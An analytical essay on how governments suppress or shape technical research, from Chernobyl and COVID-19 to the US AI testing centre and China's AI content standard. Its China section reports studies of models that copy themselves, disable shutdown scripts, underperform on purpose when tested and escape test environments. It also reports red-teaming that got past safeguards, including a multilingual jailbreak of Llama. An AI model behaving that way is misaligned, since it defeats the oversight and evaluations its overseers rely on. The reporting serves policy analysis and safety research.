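INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design and found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Soviet experts had told INSAG that the operators were forbidden to run the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. INSAG still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor, and it could not say for certain what started the surge. It attributed the wider failure to a weak regulator, pressure to produce electricity and poor communication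 between organisations, all of which can occur without censorship. But the false explanation of the Leningrad accident and the omission in Vienna went beyond poor communication, because both kept a design fault from people who needed to know about it.

### COVID-19: the genome and the origin

The Chinese government restricted research on COVID-19 almost from the start, but the restrictions affected some findings far more than others. By 5 January 2020, three government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had decoded the new virus's genome. The National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. The commission later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and make sure the laboratories' results agreed. Zhang published his sequence anyway on 11 January, and the government laboratories released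 theirs the next day, according to the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Until then, scientists in Bangkok who had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

The sequence was released late, but it was accurate. For *A new coronavirus associated with human respiratory disease in China* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), Zhang's team sequenced a sample from one patient, who worked at a Wuhan seafood market, and put the full genome of 29,903 letters in a public database. Another group confirmed the findings in other patients, and any laboratory with a patient sample could do the same. *Potential Rapid Diagnostics, Vaccine and Therapeutics for 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* reports that the researchers in Germany who designed the first validated test for the virus used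 the released sequence to choose the test's components.

Early clinical knowledge also came from China. *An evidence-based framework for priority clinical research questions for COVID-19* notes that the first combined data on patients described 41 people in hospital, six of whom died. Doctors abroad could soon compare these patients with their own. Research on the virus's origin was different, because much of the evidence was in Wuhan's markets, hospitals and laboratories.

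Controls on publication tightened in the following weeks. In early March the State Council, China's cabinet, put all publication on COVID-19 under a task force. The order, which the Associated Press obtained, told propaganda and public opinion teams to guide the process and threatened to hold accountable anyone whose unauthorised paper caused "serious adverse social impact". A notice dated 7 April, apparently from the education ministry, required papers on the virus's origin to be approved by both a university committee and the ministry. Other COVID-19 papers needed only the committee's approval.

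*China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (Silver and Cyranoski, 2020) reports that several scientists in China welcomed the vetting. Weak papers were spreading quickly, including one that blamed snakes for the outbreak. Alice Hughes, a conservation biologist, said that the science ministry had approved one of her papers within 72 hours and that China was still publishing papers on the virus's origin. Other scientists had not heard of the rules. The Associated Press later reported that very few papers were still coming out, but it gave no count.

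There may also have been little to publish. In *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins* (Kang, Cheng and McNeil, 2020), Zhang says, "We've been looking, but we haven't found it." A public health expert who works with China's disease control centre told the same reporters that whether findings get published "all depends on the outcome". Both accounts could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each explains the lack of published findings.

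At least one finding became sensitive after scientists had published it. In February 2020 Wu and colleagues reported that the Wuhan market had sold live wild animals, including hedgehogs and badgers. According to the Associated Press' *Toxic*, when a World Health Organization (WHO) team visited in January 2021, the Chinese official in charge arranged for market workers to tell the team that the market had not sold live wild animals. He also had recent photographs of wildlife at the market cut from the final report.

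In June 2025, a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, with the virus passing from animals to people, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. According to WHO (2025), China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or information about laboratory safety in Wuhan.

China allowed such research after an earlier outbreak. The government hid infections at the start of the SARS epidemic in 2003, but after the WHO complained publicly, it fired officials and made reforms. Foreign and Chinese scientists later worked together to trace that virus to bats. The government had already admitted its mistakes, so the scientists had less left to expose.

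### Political interference in American public health research

Democratic governments interfere with science too. Two groups, #DefendResearch and Research Consulting, drew on 244 scholarly and news sources to document how the Trump administration has treated public health research since January 2025. In *Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research*, Salmon (2026) reports that the administration disrupted almost 6,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health, worth nearly $15 billion. Officials removed vaccine information from a government website and altered research datasets, often without explanation. They also dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on immunisation.

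The groups set out to show interference, so their collection can't be used to estimate how much federal research went on undisturbed. It does show that technical subjects have little protection from it. Vaccine safety is as technical as reactor design, but it became political because the government's supporters disagreed about it.

The American researchers had ways to resist that Soviet and Chinese scientists lacked. They could publish a list of what officials had done, and many grants resumed after legal challenges. But these responses did not reduce the government's control over federal data, grants and agencies. Some researchers changed their plans in advance to avoid trouble. Officials also ended surveys on maternal health, food security and food poisoning, which left gaps in the data that courts cannot fill, even though they can order deleted pages restored.

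### Conditions for separation

Technical work stayed sound most reliably when three conditions held: people outside the government's control could check the result, officials needed to know the truth, and the truth did not embarrass them. Soviet bomb physics met the last two, and the explosion showed that the physics was right. The release of the coronavirus genome came close to meeting all three but was still more than a week late.

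The condition about need is easy to misjudge because a country and its officials can need different things. The Soviet Union needed safe reactors, but the people who could have disclosed the control rod fault had designed the reactor or were responsible for it. A better question is what the officials who control publication stand to lose from disclosure.

Outside checks can compensate when embarrassment keeps officials from being open, though not always in time. They exposed the rod fault about a year after the accident, but they have not settled where the coronavirus came from. Suppression is also harder to uncover than it looks from the historical record, because historians can only write about the cases that somebody uncovered.

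The table applies these conditions to some AI safety questions.

| Safety question | Can outsiders check? | Do officials need the truth? | Would a bad answer embarrass them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an open-weight model help people make biological weapons? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Can a closed model carry out serious cyber-attacks? | Partly; full tests need the developer's help | Yes | Usually not |
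| Does a model behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it? | Partly; easier with open weights | Yes | Usually not |
| Why did an AI system fail while the government was using it? | Rarely; the agency holds the records | The country does, but those responsible may not | Yes |
| Does a model hide facts that the government dislikes? | Yes, if they can use the model | Not if the government wants them hidden | Yes |
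| Does a government use AI to track dissidents? | Rarely | They already know | Yes |

The questions about weapons, cyber-attacks and hidden misbehaviour are most like the case of the genome, so published findings on them deserve consideration wherever they come from, including China, though they may appear late.

The failure of a government's own AI system is closest to the Chernobyl case. An explanation that blames the operator will suit the officials who bought the system, and outsiders will rarely have the records to challenge it. This is so even though the problem may look purely technical and the engineers investigating it may be free to discuss it among themselves.

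The last column can also change. If a government has promoted a company as a national champion or put its model into the army, a bad result about that model becomes embarrassing for officials. They may then allow the test but decide whether to publish only after seeing the result.

When researchers cannot say openly what went wrong, they may still be able to release data. The Soviet delegation's measurements helped foreign analysts find a fault that the delegation had left out of its explanation. Model weights and complete test transcripts could similarly help outsiders find undisclosed faults in an AI system, provided that nobody had first removed the evidence of them.

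## Government review before publication: the United States AI testing centre

In October 2024 the US government helped organise a public exercise in which volunteers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. By November 2026 its AI testing centre had stopped publishing research, and the centre's staff were reportedly answering to the White House. Officials made several separate decisions in between. There is public evidence of some, such as an executive order and a deleted web page, but reporters learned of others only from unnamed sources.

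### The unpublished report of 2024

The exercise was a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The standards agency NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, began with an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in fairly harmless settings, for instance by trying to make a meal planner give bad advice about food. The organisers picked the main event's testers from the 30 highest scorers. The event took place in Arlington, Virginia, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security.

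There the testers attacked office software and other products that four companies had submitted. They looked for failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's open-weight model Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyber-attacks. Some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use.

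The testers wrote a report, but NIST never published it. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Several people familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. If they are right, this was self-censorship, since they did not describe an order from the new government.

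Other possible explanations are political resistance to work on diversity, which one participant suspected, and a shift in the government's attention to weapons of mass destruction. The change of president cannot be the only cause, because a former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment to WIRED. In July 2025 the new administration called for similar red-teaming in its AI Action Plan, but it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its risk framework.

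Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four firms could repair their own products, but other companies that had built products on Llama had no report to learn from. Outsiders know a report is missing only because the exercise was public and its participants were free to talk about it. Even so, a year later Kennedy and colleagues attributed the event to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked their colleagues at NIST at the end of the same paper.

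### The order to stop publishing

The new administration kept the AI Safety Institute it had inherited. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It continued to publish for about a year afterwards. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Its research blog also carried findings that applied to any developer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, for example, describes a contest to develop new attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

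The centre's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was then fighting the Department of War over how its models could be used. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

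On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the announcement disappeared from the department's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's home page, which did not give the details of the arrangement. Neither the department nor the companies explained why.

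The deleted page was the closest thing the public had to a register of tests, because it named companies whose models the government would examine before release. Its deletion does not show that anyone cancelled the tests, and news reports of the announcement are still online. But without official confirmation that the agreements still stand, it is hard to know what a lack of news about testing a new Google model means.

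Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final order imposed no new mandatory rules on developers. In the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

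Two parts of the order affect what the public can learn about AI models. One set up a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. The other created the classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Budd (2026) notes in his letter to the White House that the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, are responsible for this process. Their agencies also decide how capable a model must be to fall under it.

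A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The government has not published the instruction, and the press accounts rely on unnamed sources. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

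Implementing the order does not fully explain the pause. According to Budd, the classified process covers cyber capabilities, while CAISI's reports had also covered general ability and safeguards against misuse. The government finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August, but the reports had still not resumed three months later. CAISI's parent agency also kept talking about AI tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late July the agency announced a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

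It is also unclear which models the instruction covers. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, refers to "leading AI models", which could mean American models, Chinese models or both. If the instruction applied only to American models, the centre could still publish bad news about foreign ones, as it did with GLM-5.2. Readers would then see the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones, and could easily conclude that the American models were safer.

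### The secret testing framework

On 4 August, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went to the White House to go over the new framework for pre-release tests. The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile* describes the framework as largely classified and says the tests measure how well models break into computers. Five weeks later, CBS News (2026) found that the White House had still not released the framework.

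Officials call the framework voluntary. *AISN 79*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, warns that they may enforce it in practice, because the government had already tried several times to restrict access to powerful models on security grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants Congress to give the job to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer and Trahan disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both object to the secrecy.

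Secrecy about the criteria also makes the results hard to use. If a company releases a model after a government review, customers cannot know whether the reviewers looked at anything besides hacking, what would have counted as a failure, or whether the company fixed any problems they found. Customers may still take the release as a sign that the government considers the model safe, but a statement that it has "completed government review" adds very little to what the company says about it.

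The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the suit on 3 September. The first documents, totalling 132 pages, arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

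The group and the government reached an agreement later in September, but the government has not released the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the newest report on the case, describes a letter in which the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The lawsuit has confirmed who discussed the framework and shown that the government will resist disclosing even the rules of its tests, but it has not uncovered any corruption so far.

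### Control by the White House

The White House began to take control of the testing centre before the June order. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays The Information's account. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

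The centre was by then called CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name is therefore probably weak evidence about the centre's work.

Some people told ABC News that a closer link to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. But the White House also promotes the American AI industry. In October Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. Officials with that goal would not welcome a report that a leading American model is dangerous, and they may now decide whether it is published.

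The centre's staff also lost a formal protection. The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy sets rules for how officials treat the work of government scientists. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, August 2026) revealed that the department had deleted the policy's ban on political interference. The deletion came after the Census Bureau, which also belongs to the department, issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with Trump. Nothing links the deletion to AI, and a written ban would not have stopped a determined official. But a scientist at the testing centre who is told to soften a finding can no longer cite the ban.

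None of this shows that anyone has changed a verdict. The critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute findings, but they do not identify a report in which this happened. The evidence that officials withheld findings is much stronger, because several people described the instruction and the reports then stopped. Withholding findings does readers less damage than altering them would. If the centre starts publishing again under White House management, its new reports will need more outside checks than the old ones did.

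The arrangement may not last, because whoever next takes charge of the government's AI policy could let the centre publish again as easily as their predecessors stopped it. Susie Wiles coordinated that policy for eight months as White House chief of staff but no longer holds that post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes officials trying to fill the gap.

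### What security can justify

The government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It shared the model with 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House objected, partly on national security grounds, when Anthropic wanted to add another 70. In the summer, AI systems undergoing hacking tests broke into real companies twice in two weeks. If the testing centre published the flaws such a model finds, or the prompts that get past its safeguards, attackers could use them until someone fixed the problem. Findings about biological risks may need to stay secret for longer, because protecting people against a new pathogen is harder than patching software.

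These reasons apply to attack methods, unrepaired flaws and test questions, but hardly to the fact that a test took place. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the government tested a certain model in March. If the date would reveal an unreleased product, the centre can wait until the product is out. A general description of the testing method is also fairly safe to publish if the questions stay private.

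A summary verdict is a harder case, because criminals who read that a model's safeguards are weak know which model to try. With a closed model, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before the testers publish. CAISI published such a verdict on the open-weight GLM-5.2, even though secrecy would seem most useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic itself announced the dangerous abilities of Mythos. After these two disclosures, it is difficult to argue that a one-paragraph verdict on an American model would always be too dangerous to publish.

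Because the reviews are voluntary, publishing them could discourage companies from submitting their models. If a developer expects an embarrassing report, it may decline to take part, and the government would learn nothing about the model. This is a drawback of publication, but it is a commercial reason for secrecy rather than a security one. The government could reduce the risk by giving companies time to fix problems and reply before it publishes.

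In his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd, a Republican who supports the order's security aims, argued that publishing findings serves American interests. He wrote that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. The benefit to businesses is a stronger reason to publish unfavourable findings about Chinese models than about American ones, but the benefit to researchers applies to both, since a tester can learn as much from a flaw in an American model.

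The centre's history suggests that secret and public work can coexist. It leads a task force on national security risks from AI that includes the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST reports that the task force was still expanding in May 2026, the month the centre published its second evaluation of DeepSeek. Models have become more dangerous since then, which may justify withholding more detail but does not explain why the centre stopped publishing reports.

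Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust officials who say that secrecy is necessary. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has weakened that trust by gutting agencies, sending mixed signals on regulation and giving way to outside interests. The Brennan Center often criticises the administration, but even an honest official would struggle to earn trust while the verdicts, methods and rules are all secret.

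### British practice

Britain's AI Security Institute handles similar secrets and still publishes. In May 2024 it released results for five leading models identified only by colour, so readers learned how weak current safeguards were without learning which product to attack. In December 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly published the results of their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which shows that the American government was once willing to publish findings on a leading American model by name.

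More recently, the institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The Center for AI Safety mentions this finding when discussing reports that the White House planned to extend its secret framework to open-weight models. People outside government can use the figure to judge whether such an extension makes sense, and it would not help anyone carry out an attack.

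The British institute also keeps some methods and results private, and ministers have excluded bias and freedom of speech from its agenda. Its advantage over the American centre is that it still publishes findings on the questions it is allowed to study. Because it also tests American models, it can supply some of the findings that the American centre no longer publishes, as long as American companies keep giving it access.

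## Political content rules as safety law: China

The American dispute was about whether officials would let a testing centre publish its findings. Chinese regulators exert influence earlier, by defining a safe model partly in political terms. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it must test whether the chatbot harms the national image or promotes terrorism. Chinese scientists also publish a good deal of research on AI-assisted weapons and on models that deceive their testers. Both the required testing and this research are called "AI safety", but they support very different safety claims.

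### From core socialist values to test questions

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese officials drafted rules for generative AI that first required all training data to reflect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of approved principles. As The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* explains, this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because early Chinese models were built on open ones such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain information censored in China.

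The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Their political duty applies mainly to what a service produces. Providers must uphold core socialist values and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or harms the national image. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory may study a model that would fail the assessment.

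TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into numerical requirements. It published a technical document in February 2024 and then a full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

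| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
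| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Under the standard, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. They draw at least 1,000 at random for people to grade and at least 1,000 for software. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and update it weekly. They may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

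Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test when a model declines to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in the other. The questions it must answer cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its model silent about China. The developer's safest course is probably to teach the model the official account. This is worse for users than a refusal, because after a refusal they at least know that something is missing.

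The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample rather than to each risk, so a pass gives little assurance about any single risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all of those and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else acceptably. The same is true of questions about subverting the state, although the regulator would presumably be less lenient about those failures.

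The standard lets developers word the questions themselves. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write one set of sample questions, which shows how broadly developers may interpret the risks. According to the China Media Project, the questions class Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and treat academic research or public artwork as a possible form of terrorism and extremism.

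Providers must complete the filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before they can legally launch a model. The China Media Project describes the CAC as directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department. The standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations and its use of personal data, but not about its test scores, so outsiders may know that a chatbot has passed without knowing how well it did or on which questions. The regulator may not have reliable information either. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

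According to the standard's introduction, the rules are needed because generative AI has created many new cybersecurity risks and urgently needs "safety baselines". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it for a medical error, a software flaw or a threat to the party. Much of the list, including privacy, discrimination and bad medical advice, also concerns regulators in many other countries.

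The list does not name help with biological or chemical weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of human control. A developer could put some of these under "national security" or the catch-all entry for other illegal content, but is not required to. The February 2024 document, archived as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, did urge providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. The requirements of the national standard that followed contain no such passage. A company's announcement that its model has passed the Chinese safety assessment is evidence that the model is politically compliant, but almost no evidence about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

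### Research on weapons, deception and loss of control

Chinese researchers do study the dangers that the standard leaves out. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the six months before May 2024. Its survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found that 11 research groups had written a substantial share of them. Their subjects included removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power.

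In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a report on some 20 Chinese and Western models, which its researchers had tested for seven risks: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-copying and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory's risk framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed further or released.

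No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber-attacks. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings were similar to those of Western laboratories. This is some evidence that the findings were accurate, since the Western teams had no reason to protect Chinese companies. But the report's reassuring findings are now dated. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

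Other Chinese teams have studied whether models can copy themselves, which would make them harder to shut down. In December 2024 Pan Xudong, Yang Min and two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told them to make a working copy of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine out of ten. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment showed that they could copy themselves, not that they would do so without being told. In 2025 a team at the Shanghai laboratory tested whether they would, giving 21 models realistic tasks such as managing the load on a group of servers. Under pressure, more than half exceeded the team's risk threshold for uncontrolled copying.

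The Fudan finding is easy to check because anyone can download both models and repeat the trials. It also reflected poorly on a leading Chinese company, whose model showed the dangerous behavior more often than Meta's.

State bodies publish unfavourable results too. AI Safety in China reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. In 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for the new tests and plans to publish the results. If participation is voluntary, companies whose models do poorly on safety may stay away, and the published results would then make the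 industry look safer than it is.

Chinese scientists have also published on making protein-design models safer and on AI agents that disguise their misaligned actions, a subject AI Safety in China covers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

TC260, the committee behind the content standard, has included these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. It published the second version in September 2025. Lin (2025) reports in a state newspaper article, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, that companies and research institutions helped draft it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

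Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released a third version, drafted under the CAC's guidance, on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour calls the validity of safety evaluations into question. Western safety researchers have the same worry, and a propaganda department would have no obvious reason to invent it.

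### Misuse by the state

These documents contain much less on misuse by the state. The 2025 standard's list of 31 risks does not include it. The list does include invasion of privacy, but as something a provider's service might do to another person. The standard also names "public security" and "social governance" among the important uses of AI for which providers need suitable protective measures, but it does not address the possibility that the police might use a model unlawfully.

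Framework 3.0 does not mention misuse by the state in its principles or in its accounts of the risks from flawed models, AI agents and robots. The only states those parts describe as causing harm are unnamed foreign countries that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off the supply of chips and software. Misuse by the state is also absent from the research topics that Concordia AI highlighted in the summary of its 2024 survey.

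*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), an essay collection that Tsinghua University published in March 2026, excludes the subject by its title. In it, 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026) discuss terrorists and international criminal gangs, and how China and the United States might stop them.

Censorship may not be the reason for that choice. The essays grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. Rival governments can discuss terrorism without accusing each other. The American testing centre's remit does not mention state misuse either. Chinese scholars may have written about it elsewhere, but someone who read only these documents would not learn that a government's own use of AI can be a safety problem.

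### Whether content control crowds out other work

Some observers think political control leaves less room for other safety work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators who focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse, and laboratories that treat safety as compliance. Three of its contributors attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Concordia AI's 2024 survey also found that Chinese industry bodies focused on content.

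CAICT's priorities also seem to fit this view, though the reason it gave for them is not political. In a report on AI safety, it acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that loss of control is unlikely in the near term. Many Western experts have said the same.

The opposing view is that content control and frontier research proceed together. As China's content rules became more detailed, loss of control became more prominent in the frameworks, and state bodies began to test for it. Work on such dangers should have stalled if the content rules were using up the country's safety researchers. Some researchers work on both content rules and frontier risks. The main drafters of the 2025 content standard include Pan Xudong and Yang Min, who ran the Fudan experiment on self-copying models. DeepSeek and the Third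 Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft it.

This evidence cannot show how much frontier research there would have been without the content rules. Pan and Yang could have run more experiments in the time they spent on the standard.

Content control probably reduces the safety work that companies do before release more than it reduces the research that scientists publish. A company that ignores the keyword list and the political test questions risks being unable to launch its chatbot, but a company that never tests whether its chatbot helps with biological weapons has broken no explicit requirement of the standard. A company with few safety staff will naturally assign them to the tests it must pass. University researchers do not face that choice, because they do not need to file a model with the regulator before writing a paper about it.

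This could change if regulators made frontier tests compulsory. In a report on AI agents, TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, including one on security testing. Concordia AI thinks a general security framework will probably come first. TC260's report deals mostly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act. If the CAC required such tests for filing, companies would have a commercial reason to run them. As with the present tests, outsiders would learn little unless companies also had to publish the results.

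### Limits on foreign travel

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, heads of state companies and some key university researchers. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that officials had extended these limits to private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose leading AI specialists now need approval before going abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the extension began at the start of the year. It says officials grew more concerned after the American company Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

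In late September, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk carried the details in 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*. The rule is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether officials apply it to every specialist's family. A later Newtalk article, 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, reports that officials expect to add more names to the list.

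New exit rules from the State Council took effect on 15 September. They let officials stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on technology exports and could endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". People who break the law abroad may face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. The government said the rules protect sovereignty, security and development. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

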